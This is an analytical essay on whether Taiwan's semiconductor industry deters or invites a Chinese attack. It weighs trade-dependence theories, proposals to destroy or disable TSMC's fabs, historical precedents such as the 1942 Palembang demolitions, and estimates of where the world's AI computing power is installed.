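Trade makes a country richer but also leaves it open to embargoes. Copeland's trade-expectations theory holds that leaders accept this dependence and act cautiously as long as they expect trade to continue. If they expect to lose access, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to fight before it sets in. His main example is Japan, which grew through trade from 1880 to 1930, then lost access to markets as the Western powers raised barriers. After the American oil embargo of 1941, Japan went to war and took the oil fields of what is now Indonesia.

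In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) applied the theory to Taiwan. He thought China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, much as Japan's position had depended on foreign oil. If Chinese officials believed that Washington would cut off their supply of these chips, they might attack to avoid long-term decline. He therefore advised President Biden to assure Beijing that it would keep getting chips from Taiwan, even if it could not buy the most advanced machines for making them.

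Less than two months later, Washington banned the export of advanced AI chips to China. In the four years since, Beijing has spent heavily on its own chip industry and restricted exports of minerals that American companies need, but it has not attacked Taiwan. The absence of an attack counts against strong versions of the theory, in which losing access quickly leads to war. But China kept much of its access to TSMC's chips, legally or otherwise, and has not yet faced the complete cut-off that worries Copeland most.

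### Why trade did not stop Russia

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the obvious objection to any claim that trade prevents war, since more than half of the Russian government's revenue came from oil and gas exports. Copeland answers that Europe depended on Russia more than Russia depended on Europe. The European Union got about 40 percent of its natural gas from Russia and kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Putin could expect any cut in supply to raise the price and so protect his income.

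Copeland also thinks Putin expected to lose this leverage. In 2010, prospectors found about two trillion cubic metres of gas in eastern Ukraine, as much as the EU used in five years. If Western companies developed the field, Ukraine could stop buying Russian gas and sell its own to Europe. But Copeland accepts that most accounts treat Putin's fears about NATO and his wish to rebuild an empire as the main motives, and gas seems at best a secondary one. The war also began eight years after fighting in the region had made the field hard to develop.

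Russia's example is troubling for Taiwan mainly because of those political motives, since Beijing also regards its neighbour's territory as rightfully its own. Putin also badly underestimated how Europe would react, and only the losses leaders expect can deter them. If Xi Jinping believed that Taiwan would surrender within days and trade would soon recover, he would not be deterred, however large the losses turned out to be.

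### Pham and Scholten on chokepoints

Phuong Pham, a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, think both sides of this debate pay too much attention to how much countries trade. In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (Review of International Political Economy, 2026), they argue that what matters is whether the traded goods contain essential inputs from other countries, because a conqueror can't take over suppliers on another continent the way it can take over an oil field.

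They tested this on all international crises, asking which ones escalated. They used qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers list the conditions that were present or absent in each case and then look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. Suppose that crises between countries that traded heavily often escalated when the goods were simple, such as oil, but rarely did when the goods relied on inputs from many countries. The analysis would then link the combination of heavy trade and foreign inputs to less escalation, while a comparison of trade volumes alone might find nothing.

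Pham and Scholten concluded that complex production chains on the whole promote peace, and that bringing production home can make war more likely. They added a case study of the chip industry to show how this might work between China, Taiwan and the United States.

The study's method identifies patterns but doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it cannot show how much Taiwan's chips reduce the likelihood of war. The results may also depend on how the study separates simple products from complex ones. And because the sample contains only crises, it leaves out countries whose trade prevented one. The case study is even weaker evidence. China has not invaded Taiwan, but American forces and the difficulty of crossing the strait could explain that just as well as chips.

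In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) explain their idea to a general audience with a thought experiment in which TSMC can make its best chips with only Taiwanese machines, materials and software. China could then capture the fabs, keep them running and reach the technological frontier in one step, so the industry would be a reason to invade. In the notation above, W would be large, perhaps larger than P.

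The real TSMC depends on Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. If they refused to serve a captured TSMC, W would fall close to zero. Pham and Scholten therefore prefer the term "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. They think chokepoints, which are inputs that only one company or country can provide, deter far better than a large volume of trade in ordinary goods.

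Their argument answers part of Copeland's worry. Japan attacked because conquest would give it oil. If conquest would not give China chips, fear of losing access to them is a poor reason to seize the fabs. However, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) suggests that depriving the United States of the fabs could be a motive.

But the thought experiment shows only that China could not profit from captured fabs. A government that wants Taiwan for political reasons might still invade. Russia's example also counts against the deterrence argument. Pham and Scholten note that Russia could easily sell its energy exports elsewhere. Yet it also relied on Western chips and aircraft parts that it could not make itself, and it invaded Ukraine anyway. It later obtained many of these goods through third countries, as China presumably would try to do.

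The deterrent also weakens if China already lacks the inputs that others might threaten to withhold, such as EUV machines. Pham and Scholten accept this and criticise American export controls for that reason. Each new control reduces what China gets in peacetime and gives it another reason to develop substitutes, so it would lose less in a war. They recommend limiting controls to technologies with direct military uses and setting expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that this advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected a war soon might prefer to keep China's technology as far behind as possible now.

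Lighter controls are also unlikely to restore China's dependence. Christensen dates Beijing's campaign for self-reliance to about 2006, long before the restrictions on AI chips, and Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H20 and H200 suggests that the campaign would continue even then. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

### Would dependence bring the United States into a war?

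Possible American intervention is a separate reason for China to hesitate. Taiwan's chip industry strengthens that reason only if fighting could preserve the chip supply, if dependence on the chips would make an American president more willing to fight, and if China's leaders expect it to.

American forces could save the chip supply much more easily by preventing an attack or breaking a blockade early than by winning a long war on the island, because a damaged cluster of fabs would take years to rebuild. The 1991 war in Kuwait is a poor guide here. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells, but crews put out the fires within the year and the oil was still in the ground.

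Dependence might even make a president more reluctant to fight. A country that badly needs the chips may want to defend their source, but it may also accept whatever settlement restores the supply soonest. The companies in RAND's exercise preferred to keep buying even under Chinese control, and Freymann fears that the same dependence could paralyze Washington.

Some survey evidence suggests that chips make Americans more willing to fight. Fu's *Chips and democracy* reports two experiments on whether Americans would back military intervention to help another country. During a severe chip shortage, support was significantly higher if the country made advanced chips. The effect was smaller after supplies recovered. Whether the country was a democracy had a more consistent effect.

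In a 2025 Reagan Institute survey, 70 percent of Americans supported military action if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, according to the Central News Agency (2025). Support rose to as much as 78 percent when the pollsters gave reasons, Taiwan News reported. Taiwan's role in chipmaking persuaded 71 percent, while the security of other American allies and the credibility of American promises each persuaded 70 percent. The chip argument was therefore about as persuasive as arguments that would apply even if Taiwan had no fabs.

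Support also depends on how the question is worded. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports a poll in which only 43 percent supported sending troops, while 63 percent supported sending arms and supplies. "Military action" can mean escorting ships, whereas "troops" makes people think of casualties. In any case, a president would have to decide within days, with advisers who know much more about Taiwan than the average voter.

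American interest in Taiwan is certainly older than the island's chip industry. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) makes this point in calling the silicon shield a myth. President Truman decided in January 1950 not to defend Taiwan, then sent the Seventh Fleet to protect it in June, when the Korean War began. Chinese planners have prepared for American intervention since at least the crisis of 1996. Chips can strengthen Beijing's existing expectation that the United States would intervene, but there is little direct evidence that they have done so.

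Taiwan's government is trying to strengthen whatever deterrence its chip industry provides. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington could not win the technological competition with China without Taiwan, which he called "indispensable". According to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), the State Department replied by praising the trade relationship and TSMC's investment in Arizona. That reply falls well short of a promise to defend the island. The Stimson Center thinks joint work on AI chips could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing.

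In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) of the think tank Defense Priorities thinks instead that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would not justify a war with China, a highly motivated nuclear power, close to its own coast. He welcomes new American fabs but warns that TSMC's investment may come to look like "a large bribe" for military protection. He thinks the company's presence in the United States could give Americans a sizeable economic interest in defending Taiwan.

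The Arizona fabs could contribute to this because, for some years, they will still need support from Taiwan, and thousands of American jobs will depend on a Taiwanese company. Goldstein acknowledges, though, that the fabs should make the United States less dependent on the island. His warning is consistent with the claim that chips would draw the United States into a war, since he fears that they might.

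*Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), published by his think tank, Defense Priorities, suggests that belief in the silicon shield has probably helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low. If so, that belief has made an attack easier. The effect may be fading, since President Lai said in 2025 that he aimed to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2030.

### Whether fabs abroad weaken the shield

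Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will care less about the island once America can make its own chips. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking capacity to America. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade negotiators, rejected the idea within days. Asia Times linked her answer to a widespread belief in Taiwan that the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips helps protect the island.

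Pham and Scholten share part of this worry. They expect that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it made enough chips to get through a war without Taiwan's. They object to any attempt to reproduce the whole supply chain inside the United States, but not to a TSMC fab in Arizona, which gives Washington some insurance while production still depends on suppliers in several allied countries.

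Others reply that Taiwan gains from spreading production. An October 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times argued that TSMC becomes more valuable to the world if it builds abroad and keeps its research at home, because customers no longer see it as a single point of failure. Glenn Tiffert, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, urged Taiwan to expand production with trusted partners overseas and to keep resources for its other industries, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026).

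Keeping the research in Taiwan would preserve some American dependence, but of a less urgent kind. Customers would run short of chips within weeks if the fabs stopped, whereas if only the research stopped, fabs abroad could keep making existing chips and the harm would appear years later, when the next manufacturing process wasn't ready. A president in a crisis would probably feel much less pressure from that delayed harm.

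The question is somewhat theoretical for now, because the Stimson Center considers American fabs unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future. TSMC's schedule for its Arizona fabs supports this assessment.

Even with TSMC fabs in Arizona, China would still face most of the same potential losses. Chinese phone makers could not count on buying American-made chips during a war with the United States, so they would lose their supply wherever TSMC had built its newest plants. Relocation would mainly reduce American losses, which might weaken Washington's interest in defending Taiwan but would also make it harder for Beijing to pressure Washington into giving way by threatening a chip shortage.

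## Could China capture the fabs, and should they be destroyed first?

If Pham and Scholten are right, China would gain little by capturing TSMC, because foreign suppliers would refuse to serve it. Some American strategists don't want to rely on that refusal and have proposed that Taiwan, or even the United States, destroy the fabs before Chinese troops could take them. This is a scorched-earth policy, a term that also covers disabling the fabs without wrecking them. The case for such a policy depends on what China could do with captured fabs.

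### What an occupied fab would need

Fighting might ruin the fabs before anyone captured them. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026). Even if China took the fabs undamaged, they would still need constant supplies and skilled work.

| What the fab needs | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
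|---|---|---|
| Electricity and clean water | Taiwan, mostly using imported fuel | Production stops, and unfinished wafers may be lost |
| Working clean rooms | TSMC's staff and local contractors | Dust spoils chips, so yields fall |
| Parts, repairs and software for the machines | The Netherlands, the United States and Japan | EUV machines stop soon, others as their parts wear out |
| Wafers, photoresist, gases and other chemicals | Japan, China and others | Production stops when stocks run out, in some cases after about a month |
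| Experienced engineers | TSMC and its suppliers' local offices | Faults take longer to find, and yields fall |
| Customers' designs | Mostly American companies | The fab can only repeat old products or make Chinese designs |

China could provide some of this itself. If it controlled the sea and air around Taiwan, it could bring in fuel and repair the power grid, and it already makes many of the fluorine gases that fabs use. But it could not replace Japanese photoresist or ASML's technicians. In 2024, people familiar with ASML's EUV machines said the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without the company's spare parts, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

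"Quickly" might still mean weeks or months. The Taipei Times reported that ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which TSMC does part of the routine maintenance itself. TSMC also has more EUV machines than any other chipmaker, so an occupier could take parts from some to keep others running. Both the maintenance and the parts swapping would require TSMC's engineers to cooperate.

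TSMC's 7 nm lines would probably last longer, because that process can work without EUV. TSMC unknowingly made Huawei's Ascend dies at 7 nm until 2024, so Huawei has a suitable design. But SMIC already has 7 nm-class processes, so China would gain volume and better yields rather than a new capability. The processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of even now.

Taiwanese officials have often said that captured fabs would be useless. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October 2022 that TSMC could not continue production without key foreign components and equipment, such as ASML's. Even if China got the "golden hen", he said, it would get no golden eggs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau No Need to Destroy TSMC's Fabs if China Invades*. Taiwan's economics ministry later said that unstable electricity would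 also stop the fabs, according to yam News. Officials have an interest in saying this, because it might discourage both a Chinese invasion and American plans to bomb the fabs, but the technical facts support them on the newest processes.

### Machines to study and people who know the processes

Chinese engineers could still learn from machines that no longer worked. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed one EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied that one had reached the country (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Given its concern about one machine, Washington would worry far more about China capturing all of Taiwan's.

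In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) examined the June suspicion in light of the wide gap between owning a machine and being able to build one. Taking an EUV machine apart reveals its design but not how to manufacture its parts. Its mirrors, for example, come from the German firm Zeiss, which spent decades learning to make them accurately enough. Captured machines might help China build its own EUV machine sooner, but probably not during a war.

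TSMC's process data could be useful sooner. When the company built its fab in Nanjing, it assumed that China would intercept whatever went in or out. According to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026), TSMC kept the most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it over a dedicated encrypted line, in a form that worked only once. Staff in Nanjing had to print on magnetic paper, which set off an alarm if anyone tried to carry it out. These precautions protect data in Taiwan from people in China, but they would not protect it from Chinese troops occupying TSMC's headquarters. To keep the data from them, the company would have to move or erase it before they arrived.

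TSMC's engineers may be the most valuable thing China could capture, because it could put them to work in its own fabs. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research executive, joined SMIC in 2017 and led its development of 14 nm and later processes. An occupation would let China pressure thousands of experienced people at once. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, doubt that this would work well, because forcing people to do a job well is much harder than forcing them to stop doing something, and TSMC's output depends on precise work and extra effort. Some staff might refuse to work, and others might do only the minimum. Many of TSMC's executives are American citizens or have children who are.

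Some people in China seem to be aware of this problem. In August 2026 a Beijing-linked social media account called Hupan Kanju published a plan for TSMC after unification, which yam News summarised. It promises secure property rights, managerial independence, access to the mainland market, and shared growth for small suppliers and ordinary families. These promises might persuade some engineers to stay. But Beijing cannot guarantee ASML's parts or Nvidia's orders, so the plan would work only if foreign companies and their governments also accepted the new owner.

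### Gaining control without an invasion

Foreign companies would be more likely to accept Chinese control of TSMC if China gained it without a war. Collins and Erickson imagine how this could happen in 2027. For three months, China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships and aircraft stop for inspection. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and so are shipments of coal and gas for the power stations that serve the fabs. Other trade dries up, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion.

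The heads of SMIC and of China's state chip fund then call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51 percent of the company. If TSMC and Taiwan's government agree, Beijing will protect all traffic to the island; if not, the exercises may continue for weeks or months.

In this scenario the fabs keep running, and Washington has to decide whether to stop them by cutting off their supplies. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that American allies, and powerful groups within the United States, would oppose this because of the cost to their own economies. The company representatives in RAND's exercise reacted similarly. The value of the chips China expects to get after it acts (W in the previous section) could then be nearly as high as their value in peacetime (P). Beijing could also use chip supplies to divide the United States from its allies.

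Collins and Erickson describe the scenario as unlikely but very damaging if it happened. China would need willing sellers, and when the two wrote, American investors held 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei. They suggest that American authorities could declare coerced sales invalid, and that Taiwan's government could take a "golden share", which would give it a veto over any takeover. Britain has one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce. Taiwan has used its existing powers in a similar way. In 2015 the Chinese state-backed firm Tsinghua Unigroup offered to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing companies, and none of the deals passed the government's security review.

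A veto helps only while the government is willing to use it, and a frightened government might approve the sale to end the pressure. A threat to blow up the fabs if China invaded would not prevent the sale either, because there would have been no invasion.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021) made the best-known argument for such a threat in *Broken Nest*, an article in a US Army journal. The title refers to a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

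McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If Beijing believes this, an American threat to fight is not very credible, and carrying it out could lead to a nuclear war. McKinney and Harris therefore want to deter China mainly by punishment, making the consequences of conquest so bad that Beijing would prefer the status quo.

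They propose that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades. They chose TSMC because it was China's most important chip supplier, and Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the chips the country used in 2020. Losing TSMC would paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years afterwards. They expect this prospect to frighten the Communist Party because its legitimacy rests on promises of growth and stability.

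China would have to believe that Taiwan would destroy its fabs. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy them automatically once an invasion was confirmed, so that Taiwan's leaders could not back out. Taiwan could also announce now that it would never let its chip industry fall into enemy hands. The United States and its allies could offer refuge to skilled workers and plan their rapid evacuation.

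McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it large amounts of ore, so Germany had a considerable reward for keeping the peace. McKinney and Harris want to pair the threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs with a reward for peace too. Washington would state that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not feel it was losing the island by waiting.

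Besides the threat to the fabs, their plan includes sanctions, guerrilla resistance and possibly Taiwanese missile attacks on chip factories in mainland China. They write that none of these punishments would be enough alone. They also admit that destroying the fabs would do great economic damage, and that China might still attack American forces if it saw the United States as a participant.

The argument's weakest assumption is that destroying the fabs would add much to what China would lose anyway. A war would interrupt TSMC's exports for a long time whether or not anyone demolished the fabs. If foreign suppliers withdrew, W would already be close to zero, and a demolition plan could hardly reduce it further. The plan would mainly deter a Chinese leader who expected those suppliers to return after a few months. Such a leader might exist, since boycotts often weaken with time, but he would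 also have to believe that the demolition would be carried out.

Even with an automatic mechanism for destroying the fabs, someone has to decide what counts as an invasion, and a false alarm would destroy Taiwan's most important industry for nothing. If leaders can cancel the destruction, Beijing can hope that they will. They would have good reason to, because early in a war they might still expect to win and would want the fabs afterwards.

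### O'Brien and the French fleet

Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in the first Trump administration, brought the idea to a wider public. In November 2022 he said he didn't think the United States would ever let China take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. Semafor's *The US would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* reported that he went a little further in March 2023. He said control of the fabs would make China "the new OPEC of silicon chips" and that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands".

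He compared this with Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940. France had surrendered to Germany, and the British feared its warships would join the German navy. They attacked the ships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed more than 1,000 French sailors, who had been their allies a few weeks earlier. Kumar writes that the attack has become a reference point in policy discussions about chips.

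O'Brien was more concerned with what China would gain than with deterring an attack, so his argument could hold even if "Broken Nest" failed as a deterrent. But his comparison of the fabs to captured warships is poor, because Germany could have put new crews on the ships and used them fairly soon, whereas China could not keep TSMC's newest lines running without foreign help. Without chips to sell, China also could not act like OPEC. It could deny chips to the world by holding the fabs idle, but demolishing them would have the same result.

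The attack also led the French government to break off relations with Britain. When German troops tried to seize the French ships at Toulon in November 1942, the crews sank most of them. Governments and their sailors may be more willing to destroy their own property than outsiders expect, though often only at the last moment.

O'Brien has since said three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy TSMC, according to yam News. The same report says that Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, had repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invaded. These individuals' statements suggest that people close to power take the idea seriously, but they don't show that the United States has such a plan.

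### Switching off the EUV machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded, a story the South China Morning Post carried as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. American officials had raised the issue with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. ASML told the Dutch government, when asked, that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Dutch had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

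The original report described a shut-off that ASML could carry out as part of its regular servicing and updates, which sounds more like an existing ability than a device installed to disable the machines. Later accounts may overstate how unusual this is. Kumar, for example, writes that ASML "now places a kill switch" in its machines.

The report also leaves open who would order the shut-off. ASML is a Dutch company, TSMC owns the machines, and Washington would want to be consulted. They might disagree about when to act, and switching off the machines too early would cut everyone's chip supply while Taiwan was still fighting. The shut-off covers only EUV machines, so it would not affect processes that use older lithography. The EUV machines would soon stop anyway without ASML's parts, so the shut-off would mainly shorten the time an occupier could use them.

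### Sacks's objections and Taiwan's response

The Asia specialist David Sacks argues against destroying the fabs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He doubts that chips drive Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, and expects that ruining the industry would do little to deter China, just as leaving it intact would do little to tempt it. His main objection is that demolition is unnecessary. Washington could forbid American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to support a captured TSMC, and their machinery has no real substitute.

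Sacks also thinks talk of destroying the fabs harms Taiwan's trust in the United States. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the following month China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why Washington was secretly making such a plan while claiming to want peace. When Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award, Beijing accused her party of selling Taiwan away. Sacks fears this propaganda will make Taiwanese people less willing to resist, because it suggests that their main partner cares more about chips than about them.

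His claim about propaganda is convincing as a description of Beijing's behaviour, but he offers no evidence that the propaganda has changed Taiwanese opinion. Whether the fabs would need to be demolished depends on how long an embargo would hold. Collins and Erickson doubt that allies would maintain one against a working TSMC, and Yadav and Reason, in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, think sanctions after an invasion would be hard to keep up. Still, withholding EUV parts would be easier to maintain than most sanctions because only one company makes the machines. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of AI processors into China, but a fab needs a steady supply of specific parts, as well as people who know how to install them.

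Taiwan's government has also objected to the idea of destroying the fabs. After Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that Washington might evacuate TSMC's engineers in the worst case, Chen Ming-tong denied that anyone planned to do this or to destroy the fabs, according to Taiwan News. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the military's war games had not included evacuating engineers. Officials also said that there was no such "plot" (Chung, *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers*). In 2023 Taiwan said that it would defend TSMC against American bombing (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*). Because Taiwan has promised to resist the plan, it is hardly credible as a joint deterrent.

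*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, also argues against destroying TSMC, because Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips and losing the supply would weaken its defence. This matters less than it might seem, because most weapons use older chips, and chips from new wafers could not be built into missiles in time for a short war. The article recommends threatening China with a chip embargo instead.

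### Destroying, disabling or evacuating

The policies differ in what they would keep from China. Demolition would deny it working fabs and much of the equipment, but not the engineers. Disabling the EUV machines would stop the newest production lines but leave the hardware for Chinese engineers to study. Evacuating the engineers would deny China their expertise and, since the fabs depend on it, much of its ability to run them.

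| Policy | Can Taiwan reverse it? | Would Beijing believe the threat? | Likely effect on Taiwan's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the fabs | No, rebuilding would take years | Doubtful, since Taiwan would bear most of the cost | Lost livelihoods, and a propaganda gift to Beijing |
| Disabling the EUV machines | Probably, if ASML returns to restart them | More likely, since ASML has reportedly said it can do so | Little before a war |
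| Evacuating engineers | Yes, if they are willing to come back | Doubtful on a large scale | Resentment, and a sense that the island is lost |

Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also consider a threat to demolish the fabs weak. They think a threat to impair the equipment would be more credible, though only as a last resort. They add that the United States would have less material reason to fight its way back to the island if the fabs were destroyed than if their machines were only disabled.

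They think an evacuation is unlikely because of the logistics. Someone would have to decide in advance which TSMC employees were irreplaceable. Those employees would probably refuse to leave without their families, and they would compete for seats with foreigners trying to leave. An evacuation before the fighting would stop production and could set off the panic that Freymann fears. Once the fighting had begun, planes and ships might not get through. Taipei Times reported that American planning on Taiwan's chip industry intensified after Russia invaded Ukraine, with evacuation considered only for the worst case.

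A smaller effort than an airlift looks more practical. Allied governments could offer visas now to engineers who want to leave and to their families, and the growing fabs in Arizona and Japan could employ them. This would save some knowledge, but it might also drain Taiwan of skilled people in peacetime. Taiwan's government would dislike that for the same reasons it restricts the export of its best processes.

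### The Dutch East Indies in 1942

Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, largely for their oil, and the Dutch responded with a scorched-earth policy. Japan produced only about 10 percent of the oil it needed, and the American embargo of 1941 had cut off its biggest supplier. The largest prize was Palembang in Sumatra, which had two refineries on opposite sides of a river.

Dutch officials boasted that they would release 10,000 tonnes of oil a day into the river Musi and burn any fleet that came up it, according to de Vries in *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies*. Japan attacked anyway, but the threat influenced how. In February 1942, almost 600 Japanese paratroopers landed by surprise to seize the refineries before the Dutch could demolish them.

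The Dutch commander wanted to delay demolition as long as possible, and the oil companies had persuaded the army to plan only limited destruction. The order to demolish the Pladjoe refinery came in the middle of the night, and his troops rushed so much that they left the plant and its huge storage tanks almost undamaged. Demolition destroyed about 80 percent of Soengei Gerong, the American-owned refinery opposite. Journalists did not know about this difference, and *Biggest in History*, a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, called Palembang the greatest deliberate destruction the world had seen.

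Van de Water (2023) reports in *The road to drain or gain* that the whole colony's output in 1943 was 90 percent of its 1938 level. This puts the 1938 total at about 7.2 million tonnes, which can be compared with the other periods.

| Period | Oil output | Share of 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1942 to March 1943 | 4 million tonnes | 55% |
| 1943 | 6.5 million tonnes | 90% |
| 1945 | 0.85 million tonnes | 12% |

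Some installations were working again within weeks, but De Vries writes that the Palembang refineries took six months to resume production. In a wartime estimate held by History Commons, the Allies expected that repairing refineries would take considerably longer than drilling new wells. Japan sent 4,000 oil technicians to the Indies, 70 percent of all its skilled oil workers. Even so, it got little oil at first. In the year to March 1943, only 40 percent of the output, about 1.6 million tonnes, went to Japan. This is close to an Allied estimate from the time, in another History Commons document, that Japan had obtained 11 million barrels in 1942, or roughly 1.5 million tonnes.

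The demolitions therefore deprived Japan of perhaps a year of full production at a critical time, but they did not deny it the oil for long. More damage came later, when Allied forces sank the tankers and bombed the refineries, and the Japanese had too few skilled people to maintain the equipment after they sent the last Western employees to prison camps.

A demolished fab would be much harder for China to restore than the Indies' oil industry was for Japan. The oil was still in the ground after the pumps were wrecked, and some of the crude could be burned as fuel oil without refining. Japan also had engineers who knew how to run a refinery, whereas SMIC's engineers have never run EUV machines in volume production. To rebuild, China would need machines that it cannot buy or make.

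But the same dependence makes demolition less necessary. The Allies eventually deprived Japan of the oil by cutting off shipments, but this took several years and heavy losses. Foreign governments could deprive China of TSMC's best chips much sooner by refusing to provide parts and service, as long as they kept refusing. The best remaining argument for destroying the fabs is that these governments might give up after a year or two, and intact fabs would then be worth far more to China than ruined ones.

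Pladjoe also shows the danger of leaving the decision to the last minute. The Dutch were defending a colony and had already seen Japan take other oil fields, but they still waited too long because the refinery was worth so much to its owners. Taiwan's leaders would probably hesitate even longer, because they would be deciding about their own country's largest company, on which many of their citizens' jobs depend.

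## Who would hold more AI computing power after the fabs were lost

If Taiwan's fabs stopped production, very few new AI processors would be made, but those already installed would keep running. The United States would lose the source of most of its new AI processors but would still have the largest stock in the world. China has a much smaller stock, but its own fabs could continue making some. Which country would have more AI computing power in a later year depends on the size of the American head start and how fast each country could add to its stock.

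### Where the installed chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The Chinese figure includes processors that China made itself. The American share seems to be rising. It was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a yam News report on the same research.

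The estimates are based mainly on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so analysts can trace exports from the island through the countries that assemble servers to the countries that import them. Chinese processors made for the home market don't appear in these records, so Epoch AI added estimates of China's domestic production.

Counting only chips shipped on their own would badly misstate how much computing power a country holds. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* calculates that the United States must import about 15 percent of the world's chips to cover what it uses, but in American customs records it accounts for only 3 percent of world chip imports. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside phones, computers and servers. Smuggled servers are even harder to track, so China's share is less certain than America's.

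An older method adds up known data centres. By this method, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI also produced this figure, but from different evidence, so the agreement is of some value. The method works less well for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

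Counting computing power by owner instead of by location gives different shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the biggest American cloud companies. Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for those (660,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide) raises it to between 8 and 9 percent, close to the 10 percent from customs data.

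China's share of AI computing power looks larger when measured by the number of chips or the electricity they use, because its processors are weaker and need more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures computing power in gigawatts.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
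| Number of AI chips | Not given | About 18% | yam News |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five largest companies) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Electrical power of AI chips, by owner | Not given | About 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Advanced AI clusters, May 2025 | Almost 75% | Not given | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

In a war, where a chip is located would probably matter more than who owns it. Chinese companies could lose access to the processors they rent abroad, and American companies could lose access to some of their foreign data centres. The 72 to 10 split by location is therefore the best starting point for working out what would happen next.

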